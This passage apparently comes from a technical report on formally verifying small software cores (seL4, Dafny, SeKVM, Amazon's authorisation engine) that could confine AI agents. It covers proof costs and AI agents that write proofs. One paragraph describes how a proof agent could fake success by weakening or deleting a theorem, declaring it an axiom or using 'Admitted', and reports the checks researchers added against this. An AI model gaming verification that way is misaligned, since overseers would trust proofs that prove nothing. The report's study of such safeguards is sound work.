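Developers can build seL4 for different processors and with different features, and each combination needs its own proof or an extension of an existing one. By 2024 the seL4 team had verified 18 of 32 configurations, according to the seL4 Foundation's slides *sel4 verification*. The table below covers the main ones, combining the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* page with two proofs that Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed in June and August 2026.

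| Processor | Functional correctness of the C code | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Sources disagree |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | Yes, since June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except for a shortcut for common messages | Not listed | Not listed |

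The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* claims a proof down to machine code for RISC-V, but the list of configurations doesn't include that proof. The strongest set of proofs is for 32-bit Arm, which is common in small devices. Servers that run AI agents mostly have 64-bit x86 or Arm processors, and x86 has the weakest set.

The time budgets in the fourth row let a designer limit how long each program may use the processor. Heiser's example is a network driver that gets 2 microseconds in every 10. A similar limit would stop an agent's program from using all the processor's time while a monitor waits to run.

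None of the listed configurations covers the kernel's start-up code, or the hardware that controls which parts of memory a device can reach. The second gap is serious for AI. Graphics chips and network cards read and write memory without going through the processor. An older page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, explains that the proofs have to assume such devices are absent or behave properly. On a machine that runs a language model, the graphics chip does most of the computation, and a faulty or malicious driver could make it overwrite the kernel. Engineers can use the memory-control hardware to restrict the chip's access, but the seL4 proofs don't show that the kernel sets up that hardware correctly.

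All the proofs also assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. Nothing else then runs during a kernel operation, so the proof can treat the operation as one step. With two cores, a program on one core can change shared memory while the kernel is halfway through an operation on the other. For example, the program might lengthen a message after the kernel has checked that it is short enough but before the kernel copies it.

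*seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) explains why methods for small concurrent programs don't solve this. The kernel has over 500 functions, and Lewis describes it as neither small nor modular. Heiser agrees that a minimal microkernel has little internal modularity, because its functions depend heavily on one another. seL4 makes it easier to verify the rest of a system module by module, but the team couldn't verify the kernel itself that way.

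Their plan is to give each core its own copy of the kernel, with its own memory, so that the copies never interact and the team can reuse much of the existing proof, which has grown to over a million lines. Programs on different cores can still exchange data through shared memory. By 2024 they had completed the first of seven steps, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the last for the third quarter of 2028. The developers of CertiKOS had a proof for a multicore kernel in 2016. They had organised its code in layers for that purpose.

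### Annotating a loop and asking a solver

Automated verifiers leave much less for people to write. Suppose the policy checker limits how much data a user may send in a day, so it has to add up the sizes of the day's messages. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, the code might look like this:

```
function Sum(s: seq<nat>): nat {
  if |s| == 0 then 0
  else Sum(s[..|s|-1]) + s[|s|-1]
}

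method Total(sizes: seq<nat>) returns (t: nat)
  ensures t == Sum(sizes)
{
  t := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |sizes|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |sizes|
    invariant t == Sum(sizes[..i])
  {
    t := t + sizes[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here |s| is the length of the list s, and s[..i] is its first i elements. The specification, `Sum`, defines the sum of a list as its last element plus the sum of the elements before it. The line beginning "ensures" is the postcondition. The second invariant is that t is always the sum of the sizes read so far.

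The main conditions that Dafny generates from this are:

- At the start, 0 = Sum(sizes[..0]).
- If t = Sum(sizes[..i]) and i < |sizes|, then t + sizes[i] = Sum(sizes[..i+1]).
- If t = Sum(sizes[..i]) and i = |sizes|, then t = Sum(sizes).

It also generates conditions that sizes[i] exists and that the loop ends. For each condition, the solver looks for values that would make it false. If it can show that there are none, it has proved the condition.

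The solver can easily prove the first condition but may fail to prove the second, even though it is true. By the definition of Sum, the right-hand side is Sum(sizes[..i+1][..i]) + sizes[..i+1][i]. A person sees at once that taking the first i + 1 elements and then the first i of those is the same as taking the first i. The solver has to compare the two lists element by element to prove this, and it usually doesn't do so unless something in the program triggers the comparison.

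The engineer can prompt it with an assertion at the top of the loop body:

```
assert sizes[..i+1][..i] == sizes[..i];
```

Dafny must prove the assertion before it can use it, so a false assertion can't make a wrong program pass. The third condition may need a similar hint after the loop, stating that sizes[..i] is the whole list. If hints aren't enough, the engineer can look for a stronger invariant or write a *lemma*, which is a separate theorem with its own proof.

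Sometimes the solver fails because the code is wrong. In the program above, t can grow without limit. A programmer who wants speed might store it in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. If a user then sends three messages of 2 billion bytes each, the checker counts 1,705,032,704 bytes instead of 6 billion. Dafny would generate a condition that each new total fits in 32 bits, and no assertion could make that true. The programmer has to store t in more bits or refuse the message before the total gets too high. Verus, an automated verifier for Rust programs, makes the same check.

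The drawback of this convenience is a larger trusted base, which now includes the solver and the tool that generates the conditions. Both are large programs, whereas Isabelle's proof checker is small.

### Larger systems with automated proofs

In 2015, the IronFleet team at Microsoft Research used Dafny to verify two systems that each run on many computers. One keeps a service running when some of the computers crash, and the other divides a large store of data among them. The team used an intermediate description of the messages the computers exchange to prove that each system behaves like a single reliable machine. They also proved that every request eventually gets an answer if the network eventually delivers messages. This was a considerable advance, because such proofs of progress are difficult across several modules.

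Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started with several partners in 2016, aimed to verify all the software behind secure web connections. Its greatest practical success is HACL*, a library of cryptographic code. Its developers write each algorithm in the language F*, verify it with a solver's help and use a tool to translate it into C. They prove that the code meets its specification, has no memory errors, and never lets secret keys affect which instructions run or which memory addresses it reads. The last property removes a common way of working out a key by timing the program. Firefox, Linux and Python all use code from HACL*.

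Cryptography suits this work unusually well. Public standards define each algorithm in mathematical terms and rarely change, so the specification is mostly a transcription of the standard. The algorithms are also largely independent, so adding one leaves most of the existing proofs unchanged. This allowed the project's larger library, EverCrypt, to grow to over 124,000 lines of code, specifications and proofs.

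*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2024) describes how Amazon replaced the program that grants or refuses requests to its cloud services, which makes about a billion decisions a second. The old program had no formal specification and customers depended on its exact behaviour, so the team had to write a specification that matched it. They then wrote a new version in Dafny and proved that it meets the specification. The work took four years. The new program is three times as fast as the old one, and engineers can now change its code and prove that its decisions stay the same. It does the same job as the gate's may_write function, but for millions of customers, so it is good evidence that verified access control is achievable at a realistic size.

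Several recent teams have used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code. Rust's rules prevent two parts of a program from changing the same data without coordination, so engineers have to prove less about overlapping memory than they would in C. Atmosphere, a microkernel from the University of Utah, has 6,000 lines of verified Rust and about 3.3 lines of proof per line of code, compared with over 20 in seL4's first proof. Better tools explain part of the difference, but the two kernels and their specifications also differ. Atmosphere avoids most of the difficulty of verifying multicore code by letting only one core use the kernel at a time, which slows programs that call the kernel often.

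CortenMM, a memory manager for multicore machines, addresses that problem more directly. Its developers proved that its basic operations and locking scheme are correct even when several cores use it at once. VeriSMo, from a team that included Microsoft researchers, protects virtual machines on AMD processors even if an attacker controls the software that runs them.

### A small verified core inside a large old program

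Most people who want verified software already have a large unverified system that they can't replace. Many cloud providers, for example, rely on KVM, which is Linux's *hypervisor*, the software that lets one computer run several *virtual machines*. Each virtual machine looks like a separate computer to the programs inside it. KVM uses much of the rest of Linux, so verifying everything it depends on would mean verifying millions of lines of code.

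Researchers at Columbia University found a way around this in SeKVM, presented in 2021. They split KVM into a core of about 3,800 lines and an outer part with everything else, including Linux. Only the core runs with the processor's highest privileges. The outer part still does the complicated work, such as choosing which virtual machine runs next and managing devices, but it can't access a virtual machine's memory.

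Suppose the agent runs in one virtual machine and the payroll program in another. The core keeps a table that lists the owner of every *page*, a small block of memory. When the agent's machine needs another page, the following happens:

- The processor passes control to the core, which asks the outer part to suggest a free page.
- The core looks up the page in its table. If the page belongs to the payroll machine, the core refuses.
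- If the page belongs to the outer part, the core removes the outer part's access, records the agent's machine as the owner and gives it the page.
- When the agent's machine shuts down, the core wipes the page before the outer part can use it again.

An attacker who takes over Linux can suggest any page, but the core never hands over one that belongs to the payroll machine. The researchers proved in Rocq that neither the outer part nor another virtual machine can read or change a virtual machine's data. They organised the core in layers, as in CertiKOS, and made sure each refinement preserved confidentiality as well as correct behaviour.

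The proof does not cover availability. A compromised Linux can stop the payroll machine from running. Data going to a disk or a network also passes through the outer part, so the virtual machine has to encrypt it first. Protecting data without guaranteeing availability would suit many confining cores, because a stopped agent is usually less dangerous than one that can read the payroll.

Writing the SeKVM proof by hand was slow, and the researchers had to adapt some of the C code because their tools couldn't handle all of it. Some of them later built Spoq, which accepts unmodified C code. Spoq uses an ordinary compiler to translate the C into a simpler language, then builds a description of the code in Rocq. It also generates many of the specifications between layers and the refinement proofs that connect them. People still write the main specifications and any proofs Spoq can't find.

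In a Newswise press release, lead author Xupeng Li says that Spoq can produce results in about an hour, compared with months or years by hand. The research paper reports a more modest gain, with 70 per cent less proof effort to verify a newer version of the hypervisor using Spoq than to verify the earlier version. The hour presumably refers to the tool's running time, since people still had to do the remaining 30 per cent.

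Amazon has adopted a similar design in the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust program announced in December 2025 that separates customers' virtual machines on its newest Arm servers. Amazon's engineers use Isabelle to prove that one customer's machine can't read or change another's data. If the proofs hold up, this may be the most important example for AI developers, since many already run their agents on rented servers of this kind.

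### What the successes have in common

The table gives rounded sizes, mostly from the first complete proof of each system. The sizes are not strictly comparable, because some teams count specifications as proof and others don't.

| System | Property proved | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Functional correctness, integrity, availability, confidentiality | 8,500 | 200,000 at first, over a million now | Electric cars, aircraft, national security systems |
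| CompCert | Machine code does only what the C program allows | 6,000 | 42,000 including the code | Commercial product, used in controls for nuclear plants' emergency generators |
| IronFleet | Functional correctness and progress | 5,100 | 39,000 | Research |
| HACL* (2017) | Functional correctness, no memory errors, no timing leaks from secret-dependent steps | 7,000 | 23,000 including the code | Firefox, Linux, Python |
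| SeKVM | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | 3,800 | Tens of thousands | Research |
| Atmosphere | Functional correctness | 6,000 | 20,000 | Research |

The 42,000-line figure for CompCert appears in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and the seL4 figures are Heiser's. All six programs together have about 36,000 lines, roughly a thousandth of Linux, and no system in the table exceeds 10,000. The systems are small partly because teams pick small targets and then shrink them further. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 20 kernels built to keep programs apart, and every one with a known size had fewer than 10,000 lines. Their designers had moved drivers and file systems out of the kernel to make a proof possible.

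The interfaces of these systems also change slowly. The C language and the cryptographic standards change over years or decades, so proofs about them stay useful. seL4 is less settled, since adding time budgets changed both its code and its interface, and verifying the change took years. Amazon's authorisation program changes more often, but its engineers mainly want to change how it reaches decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

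Someone must also be able to define correct behaviour, and failure must be serious enough to justify the work. A mistake in a compiler or a kernel affects every program that depends on it, so one proof benefits many users. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) concludes that full verification is uneconomic for most modules in modern software. The paper gives no measurements to support this, but the list of successes is consistent with it.

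Nobody has yet verified a large general-purpose system that changes every week, such as Linux, a web browser or PyTorch. LionsOS, which Heiser's group is building on seL4, is one of the most serious attempts to move in that direction. Its modules are mostly under 500 lines, and seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network chip in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same chip has 4,775. Heiser reports that automated verifiers look adequate for modules of this size, and he expects the team to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

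Even a short driver can be hard to verify, because a proof about it needs a formal description of the device. According to the summit abstracts, a group in Sydney found that manufacturers' data sheets were often wrong or incomplete. The group now derives the description from the chip's design files, which works only if those files are open. When Galois worked on an existing network driver, it had to reconstruct its model of the device from the data sheet. Modern graphics chips have secret designs and much larger drivers, so nobody outside the manufacturer can work from the design files, and reconstructing a model from the data sheet would be a huge task.

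LionsOS also owes much of its simplicity to being designed for devices such as payment terminals, where the designer fixes in advance which modules exist and how much memory each one gets. A server for AI agents has to start and stop programs all day and move resources between them. A prototype called Carrels lets LionsOS do this, and its developers report little slowdown. They have not yet announced a proof of the parts that make it flexible.

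## Estimating what a proof costs to make and maintain

Anyone who plans to verify a confining core has to estimate how many people the work will need and for how long. They have few past projects to go by. The best-known figure is that seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, but people often misquote it.

### What the effort figures include

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) breaks down the 20 person-years. About 9 went into tools, general proof libraries and extensions to Isabelle, all of which later projects can reuse. Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one took 8, and proving that the C code refines the executable specification took 3. The two specifications took only about seven person-months. The total excludes the 2.2 person-years the team spent designing and programming the kernel,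 the later proofs of integrity (about 7 person-months) and confidentiality (about 41 person-months), and the check of the machine code (about two person-years).

The 200,000-line count also needs correcting. According to microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog, the count includes tool-generated proofs, and people wrote only 165,000 lines.

Figures for other systems also differ in what they cover. *IronFleet* (2015) reports 3.7 person-years for inventing the method and building both systems, so it is hard to tell how much work a third system would take. The usual figure for CompCert's proof is 6 person-years.

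| System | Person-years | What they cover | Lines of code per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, everything in the first proof | 20.5 | Specifications, proofs, tools and libraries | 420 |
| seL4, without the reusable part | 11 | Proofs about this kernel | 790 |
| CompCert | 6 | Proof | 1,000 |
| IronFleet | 3.7 | Method, code and proofs of two systems | 1,400 |
| CertiKOS (mC2) | 4 | An earlier kernel, then adding concurrency | 1,600 |

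One person therefore verified between 400 and 1,600 lines a year, or two to seven lines per working day. This range is too wide to predict the effort a new project would need, and the systems at the bottom of the table had advantages that another project may lack. CertiKOS has a smaller top-level specification than seL4, at about 1,400 lines compared with 4,900. IronFleet's developers had the help of Dafny's solver. Even so, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users and concluded that tools of this kind remain rare in ordinary software development because they still take so much effort.

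### Comparisons with ordinary engineering and with certification

Klein et al. used SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the number of lines of code, to estimate that seL4 would have taken 4 person-years without a proof. The real project took 22.7 person-years, including design and code, between five and six times as much. Klein et al. expect that a team reusing their tools and methods could build and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years, only twice the SLOCCount estimate.

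Both ratios appear in the literature. The higher one reflects the effort the first project took, and the lower one is a forecast by the people who ran it. The 4 person-years may also be too low for a kernel, since Pistachio, an unverified microkernel built by an experienced team in Karlsruhe, took about 6.

The comparison with certification is more favourable. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating product security, with levels from EAL1 to EAL7. An industry rule of thumb puts EAL6 at $1,000 per line of code, which would be $8.7 million for seL4. Klein et al. estimate that seL4 cost $362 per line and that a repeat would cost $127. (Their first paper on the kernel gave the rule as $10,000 per line, which they later said was a typo.) The proof also establishes more than certification does, because even EAL7 doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code.

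Heiser (2021) points out in *Verification and seL4* that the $1,000 per line covers design, implementation, evaluation and certification. The seL4 figure includes no outside evaluator, so a customer who needs a certificate would have to pay for one. But the proofs of integrity and confidentiality added only $78 per line, so outside evaluation and certification could cost about $560 per line, or nearly $5 million, before the total reached $1,000 per line. The claim that proof was cheaper than high-assurance certification looks sound for a kernel of this size, though it rests on a rule of thumb and one project.

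### How a proof grows with the statement it proves

Lines of code are a poor guide to proof effort because the same code can have many specifications. Proving that save changes no file outside the folder takes less work than proving the whole third draft of its specification, though the code is the same. microkerneldude therefore calls the proof-to-code ratio meaningless and asks researchers to stop ranking systems by it. On that view, Atmosphere's 3.3 lines of proof per line of code, against about 20 for seL4, is weak evidence that verification has become six times easier.

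Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for a better guide. They took 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 work and two other large software proofs in Isabelle. For each lemma they compared two numbers:

- The size of the statement is the number of different definitions it relies on, including the definitions inside those definitions.
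- The size of the proof is the number of lines it takes to prove the lemma, including the proofs of all other lemmas it depends on.

For example, the statement "save changes no file outside the folder" relies on the definitions of save, "file" and "outside". The definition of "outside" relies on that of real(target), and save relies on every function it calls. Each definition counts once. A one-line statement can therefore be very large by this measure.

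In all six projects, the size of the proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement. For seL4's invariants, the fitted curve accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in proof size between lemmas.

Proof effort may grow faster than the size of a kernel because every operation has to preserve every invariant. With 10 operations and 10 invariants, that requires 100 small proofs, and with 20 of each it requires 400. In seL4, work on invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in the proof step between the two specifications.

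The measure has a weakness as a forecasting tool. People often state a lemma about one particular thing when it holds for anything of that kind, which makes the statement larger than necessary. Matichuk and colleagues corrected for this by ignoring definitions that the proof never used. But nobody knows which definitions to ignore until the proof exists, so an engineer making an estimate would have to guess.

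*Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) repeated the analysis on a public library of 215 Isabelle developments. For JinjaThreads, a formal model of a Java-like language, a quadratic curve explained 71 per cent of the variation with the correction and 35 per cent without it. About half of the developments fitted poorly or had too little data. The 50 or so that fitted best were mainly about software verification.

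Even among the good fits, the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. For a statement that relies on 100 definitions, that term alone predicts anywhere from 700 to about 213,000 lines of proof. So the study is fairly good evidence about the shape of the curve for software proofs, but a team needs data from its own project before it can use the curve to estimate cost.

In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues report that effort in person-weeks grew in proportion to lines of proof, and that the size of a kernel call's specification grew in proportion to the size of its C code. Combined with the link between the size of a statement and the length of its proof, these results suggest that twice as much code needs four times as much proof effort. The researchers warn that the separate studies didn't measure quite the same things, and that nobody has yet turned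 the results into a working method of prediction.

### An estimate for a million lines

PyTorch has over a million lines of code. One way to estimate the effort of proving functional correctness for a million lines is to start from seL4, which took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. A million lines is about 115 times as much code.

- If effort grows in proportion to code, the proof takes 20 × 115, or about 2,300 person-years.
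- If effort grows with the square, it takes 20 × 115², or about 264,000 person-years.
- If the code consists of a hundred independent modules of 10,000 lines, and effort grows with the square inside each one, a module takes 20 × (10,000 / 8,700)² = 26.4 person-years. All of them together take about 2,640.

The squared figures apply a law about statements to the size of code, and all three figures extrapolate from a single kernel. They illustrate how much depends on the shape of the curve and are not a forecast. At about $140,000 per person-year, the rate behind Klein et al.'s costs, the first figure comes to about $320 million and the second to $37 billion. The first is a large budget for one company, and no one would pay the second for a framework that changes every week.

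Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses the same squared law to estimate how much code people could verify at all. It sets the limit at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort needed to write the Linux kernel. Without help from AI, that would be enough to verify a codebase on the order of 100,000 lines. SQLite, at 156,000 lines, would take nearly 4,900 person-years. Today's Linux, at about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years, even starting from an optimistic 8 person-years for seL4. The essay acknowledges that it relies on one data point and leaves out the effort of writing specifications. It also treats each codebase as a single block, and that assumption alone accounts for a hundredfold difference between the second and third estimates above.

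### When further splitting stops paying

If proof effort grows with the square of code size and one undivided proof takes Q person-years, then proving k equal modules takes Q/k person-years in total. The microkerneldude post derives this result but calls it vastly over-simplified, because each module needs its own specification and someone has to prove that the modules work together. Without this extra work, splitting the code into single lines would take the least effort.

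Suppose each interface between modules takes c person-years to specify and to use in the joint proof. Splitting a system of k modules into k + 1 saves about Q/k² person-years. The work it adds depends on how the modules are connected.

If each module interacts with only one or two others, a new module adds a fixed number of interfaces, say one, and raises the total by c. Splitting further lowers the total until Q/k² = c, so the best number of modules is √(Q/c). If every module can affect every other, a new module adds k interfaces and raises the total by about ck. Splitting then lowers the total until Q/k² = ck, so the best number is the cube root of Q/c. For a million lines, with Q = 264,000 and c = 1, the best number is about 514 modules in the first case and 64 in the second.

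| Modules | Person-years if interfaces grow with the modules | Person-years if interfaces grow with the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26,410 | 26,450 |
| 64 | 4,190 | 6,140 |
| 100 | 2,740 | 7,590 |
| 514 | 1,030 | 132,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,260 | 500,000 |

In the right-hand column, a team that keeps splitting past 64 modules soon loses everything it gained from splitting. Reducing the work per interface doesn't help much there. If c falls to a tenth of a person-year, the best number of modules rises only from 64 to 138, while in the other case it rises from 514 to about 1,600.

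The value of c is a guess, but the two columns reflect a real design choice. Separation logic and a kernel that isolates its programs are both ways to keep a system in the left-hand column, because they let people prove a module without mentioning the modules it has no connection with. The functions inside seL4 are closely connected, so the kernel itself belongs in the right-hand column, and microkerneldude thinks splitting it would be unlikely to reduce the proof effort.

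The lowest totals in the left-hand column are probably too low, because a purely quadratic formula underestimates the proof that small modules need. Blanchette and colleagues fitted a curve to JinjaThreads that gives 0.12x² + 16.48x + 283 lines of proof for a statement with x definitions. Below about 137 definitions, the middle term is larger than the first. Splitting a statement doesn't reduce the middle term, which adds up to the same number of lines for ten small statements as for one that is ten times as long. The last term adds 283 lines for every statement, so it acts like an extra interface cost. The smallest system in the microkerneldude comparison shows the same effect, with 5,000 lines of proof for only 500 lines of code, well above the trend for other systems whose developers used solvers.

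The same arithmetic is encouraging for a confining core of 20,000 lines. Undivided, it would take about 106 person-years. With ten modules and few connections it would take about 21, and with five modules that all affect each other, about 31. Simple proportion gives 46. These estimates are rough, but a large company or a government could afford any of them, and the lower ones are close to what the seL4 team spent. The core's structure also keeps interfaces few, since the gate doesn't need any information about the gateway.

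### What a change to the code costs

A proof covers one version of the code. When developers change the code, part of the proof usually stops working, and someone has to repair it before the new version is verified. Klein et al. report how much work these repairs took for several changes to seL4.

| Change | How far it reached | Person-months to restore the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small optimisation, a day to write | One place in the code | About 0.1 |
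| System call that combines a short series of existing calls, a day to write | Little effect on other features | Under 0.25 |
| Fast route for common messages | A separate path through the kernel | 5 |
| New way of queuing threads | Almost every use of the scheduler | 9 |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Under 5 per cent of the code | About 12 |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12 per cent of the Haskell version changed, 37 per cent added | 18 to 24 |

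The number of lines a change touches poorly predicts the proof effort. The reply permissions were a small addition, yet they took 17 per cent of the original proof effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted access rights only under controlled conditions. Now it had to do so in the middle of delivering a message, and the team had to prove that the conditions held on many new paths through the code. On some paths they did not hold, so the team had to write special proofs or change the invariants, and each changed invariant needed a new proof for the whole kernel.

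Suppose the developers of a confining core as large as seL4 make one small optimisation a week and one change a year that disturbs the invariants as badly as the reply permissions did. The weekly changes would take about 130 days of proof work a year and the large one a person-year, for a total of more than one and a half person-years annually. After about seven years, maintenance would have taken as much work as the original proof, which took 11 person-years. If the developers made a disruptive change every month, they would need at least twelve people just to repair the proofs.

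Teams choose which changes to verify. The seL4 developers tried out kernel changes in an experimental branch and moved them into the main version only after talking to the people who would have to repair the proofs. When Klein et al. wrote their account, the verified fast path took 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, and the best unverified version took 188. The developers knew of no fundamental reason why the faster version couldn't be verified, but they weren't sure it was worth the work.

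The cost per line leaves out two savings from verification. Verified code needs no fixes for the bugs that the proof rules out, and such fixes take up much of the maintenance of ordinary software. Invariants can also make a change easier. In one case, the team used what it had already proved to cut an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

### When the proof fails and the code hasn't changed

Proofs that rely on a solver can also fail after a solver upgrade or a small edit to the program. The solver searches for a proof under a time limit, using rules of thumb to choose each step. A new version may have better rules on average but take longer on some conditions that the old version proved quickly. If the search runs out of time, the tool reports the condition as unproved. A small edit to the program can have the same effect because it changes the solver's input and therefore the order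 of the search.

Ochem, who works for AdaCore, the company that sells SPARK tools, describes proving the correctness of some code that copies data between areas of memory. Seven years later the code was unchanged and still correct, but the newest prover could no longer verify it. He knew how to repair the proof but expected it to take several days, so he kept putting it off until an AI agent did it in about an hour. This is one person's account of one program, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The claim that upgrades break proofs is credible, though, because a company that sells provers has little to gain from making it.

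The old result doesn't become false when a new solver fails to reproduce it, so the easiest protection is to keep the exact version of the solver that accepted the proof. That works for code that nobody intends to change, but a team that keeps developing its program will eventually want a newer solver, perhaps because someone has found a bug that let the old one accept false conditions.

Engineers can also reduce the solver's work by dividing a long function into short ones with their own contracts, adding assertions like the one about sizes[..i] in the Dafny program, and hiding definitions that a particular proof doesn't need. However, too many assertions cause the same problem again, because each is another condition that a future version may fail to prove. Ochem describes some of the hints in his code as brittle.

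A proof that succeeds under a generous time limit can still be fragile. If proving a condition takes 590 seconds and the limit is 600, a slightly slower search will time out. After the repair, Ochem had the agent rework the proof until it succeeded at a lower effort setting with a limit of 120 seconds, which leaves a wide margin for anyone who later runs it with a limit of 600.

People who use a proof assistant depend less on search because they write down many of the steps, so when an update breaks a proof, they can see which step failed. They still need to learn of the failure quickly. The seL4 team's system checks the proofs after every change to the code, specifications or proofs and identifies the parts that need repair. Developers can then learn about a broken invariant while they still remember the change, instead of finding many broken proofs before a release.

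A compiler can also generate part of the proof along with the code. Klein and colleagues describe Cogent, a language for programs such as file systems, whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C correctly implements the Cogent program. When a programmer edits the file system, the compiler regenerates that proof, so nobody has to repair it by hand. People still have to maintain the proof that the Cogent program meets its specification, but the Cogent program is simpler to reason about than the C. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) presents Cogent as a major step towards verified software that costs no more than ordinary code. Cogent removes the least interesting part of the repair work, but a change like the one to reply permissions, where the invariants themselves were wrong, still takes nearly as much work as before.

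## Handing the proofs to AI agents

These estimates consist mostly of the time experts spend writing and repairing proofs. AI agents can now do much of that work by trial and error, using the proof assistant's error messages to revise each failed attempt.

### The loop, step by step

The policy checker adds up the sizes of a user's messages. In a proof assistant, an engineer might describe its loop as a function run(t, s), where t is the total so far and s is the list of sizes still to add:

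- If s is empty, run(t, s) = t.
- If s has a first element x followed by a list called rest, run(t, s) = run(t + x, rest).

Let Sum(s) be 0 for the empty list and x + Sum(rest) for any other. The engineer wants a proof that run(0, s) = Sum(s) for every list s. An agent might go about it like this:

- It reads the definitions and looks for similar theorems in the project whose proofs it can imitate.
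- It writes a proof by induction on the length of the list. The empty list is easy. For a longer list, it assumes run(0, rest) = Sum(rest) and claims that run(0, s) = Sum(s) follows.
- The proof assistant rejects this step. It returns the line number, an error message and the remaining goal, which is run(x, rest) = x + Sum(rest).
- The agent works out that its assumption is about a total that starts at 0, while the goal is about one that starts at x. It splits off a more general lemma: run(t, s) = t + Sum(s) for every t and s.
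- Induction now works, because run(t, s) = run(t + x, rest) = t + x + Sum(rest) = t + Sum(s). Setting t to 0 gives the original statement, and the proof checker accepts it.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a system that runs this loop without human help. The system is called Aria and is unrelated to the British agency ARIA. Its agent is Claude Code, a general programming assistant with no special training in proofs. A driver program gives the agent one lemma at a time and allows up to 30 retries, during which the agent can see its earlier attempts and errors. Some proof commands search forever, so the driver stops any command after 300 seconds and tells the agent where it got stuck. Aria leaves the proof strategy to the model, whereas most earlier systems prescribed one, such as predicting one proof command at a time.

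### What the proof checker stops

In the blog post *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) calls proof writing one of the best uses for language models, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they make up. The result depends only on the steps of the proof, not on who or what wrote them. If a model gets one proof in a hundred right, the other ninety-nine waste computing time but do no other harm. With ordinary code, a person would have to find the one good program among the hundred.

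This protection doesn't extend to the theorem's statement. An agent that can edit the file can add the assumption that s is empty and then correctly prove the changed theorem in one line. It can also delete the theorem, declare it an axiom, or close it with Rocq's command "Admitted", which accepts a theorem without a proof. Kan and colleagues block edits that add axioms or "Admitted", and after each turn their driver checks that the target lemma is still there and unchanged. These checks don't catch errors in the original statement, and anyone who receives a finished proof still has to audit it for gaps.

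### Results on seL4

Researchers have often tested such methods on seL4. They delete the proof of a theorem, keep its statement and the rest of the project, and ask a model for a new proof. In Selene, an early benchmark of this kind, GPT-4 proved 27.06 per cent of 340 theorems.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that their model, AutoReal-Prover, proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67 per cent) from a different set. The model has about 7 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. They trained it on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with a written explanation of what it does. The model writes a whole proof at once without seeing error messages, and it gets up to 256 attempts per theorem. With five attempts it proves 37 per cent.

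AutoReal-Prover's developers also gave it the lemmas and definitions used in the human proof, help that an engineer starting a new proof would lack. On one file of 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. The proofs it found were short, averaging about two steps each (670 steps for all 341 theorems).

At the OSDI conference in July 2026, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented a program that searches for a proof one step at a time:

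- A small model trained on seL4 proofs suggests 128 possible next steps for each promising state of the proof.
- Isabelle tries them all. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the program tries real lemmas with similar names.
- Other tools look for counterexamples to the goals that remain. A goal with a counterexample is false, so the program abandons it.
- The search continues from the states the model rates highest. If it fails, the program passes the best 16 to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that calls solvers.

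The program proved 2,167 theorems, which He and colleagues report as 77.6 per cent, but they also list 692 unsolved theorems, which would make it about 76 per cent. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 per cent.

The program's success rate falls to about 20 per cent for theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. Long proofs contain most of the work, so the theorems it proved account for only 36.2 per cent of the human-written lines. He and colleagues calculate that their method saves about 80 per cent of experts' effort, but this calculation counts a one-line proof the same as a fifty-line one. When they supplied the first half of each human proof, the success rate rose only to 79.2 per cent, so the program still failed on most of the theorems it could not prove unaided.

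The rise from 27 to 52 to 78 per cent does not reliably show steady progress, because each team chose its own theorems. When He et al. re-ran Selene's method on their set with the newer model GPT-4o, it proved 5.6 per cent. Since a change of theorems and test conditions can cut a score to a fifth, the gap between 52 and 78 per cent is weak evidence about which of the two newer methods is better. The comparison with Sledgehammer is more reliable, because both methods were tested on the same theorems.

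### A general agent on Rocq projects

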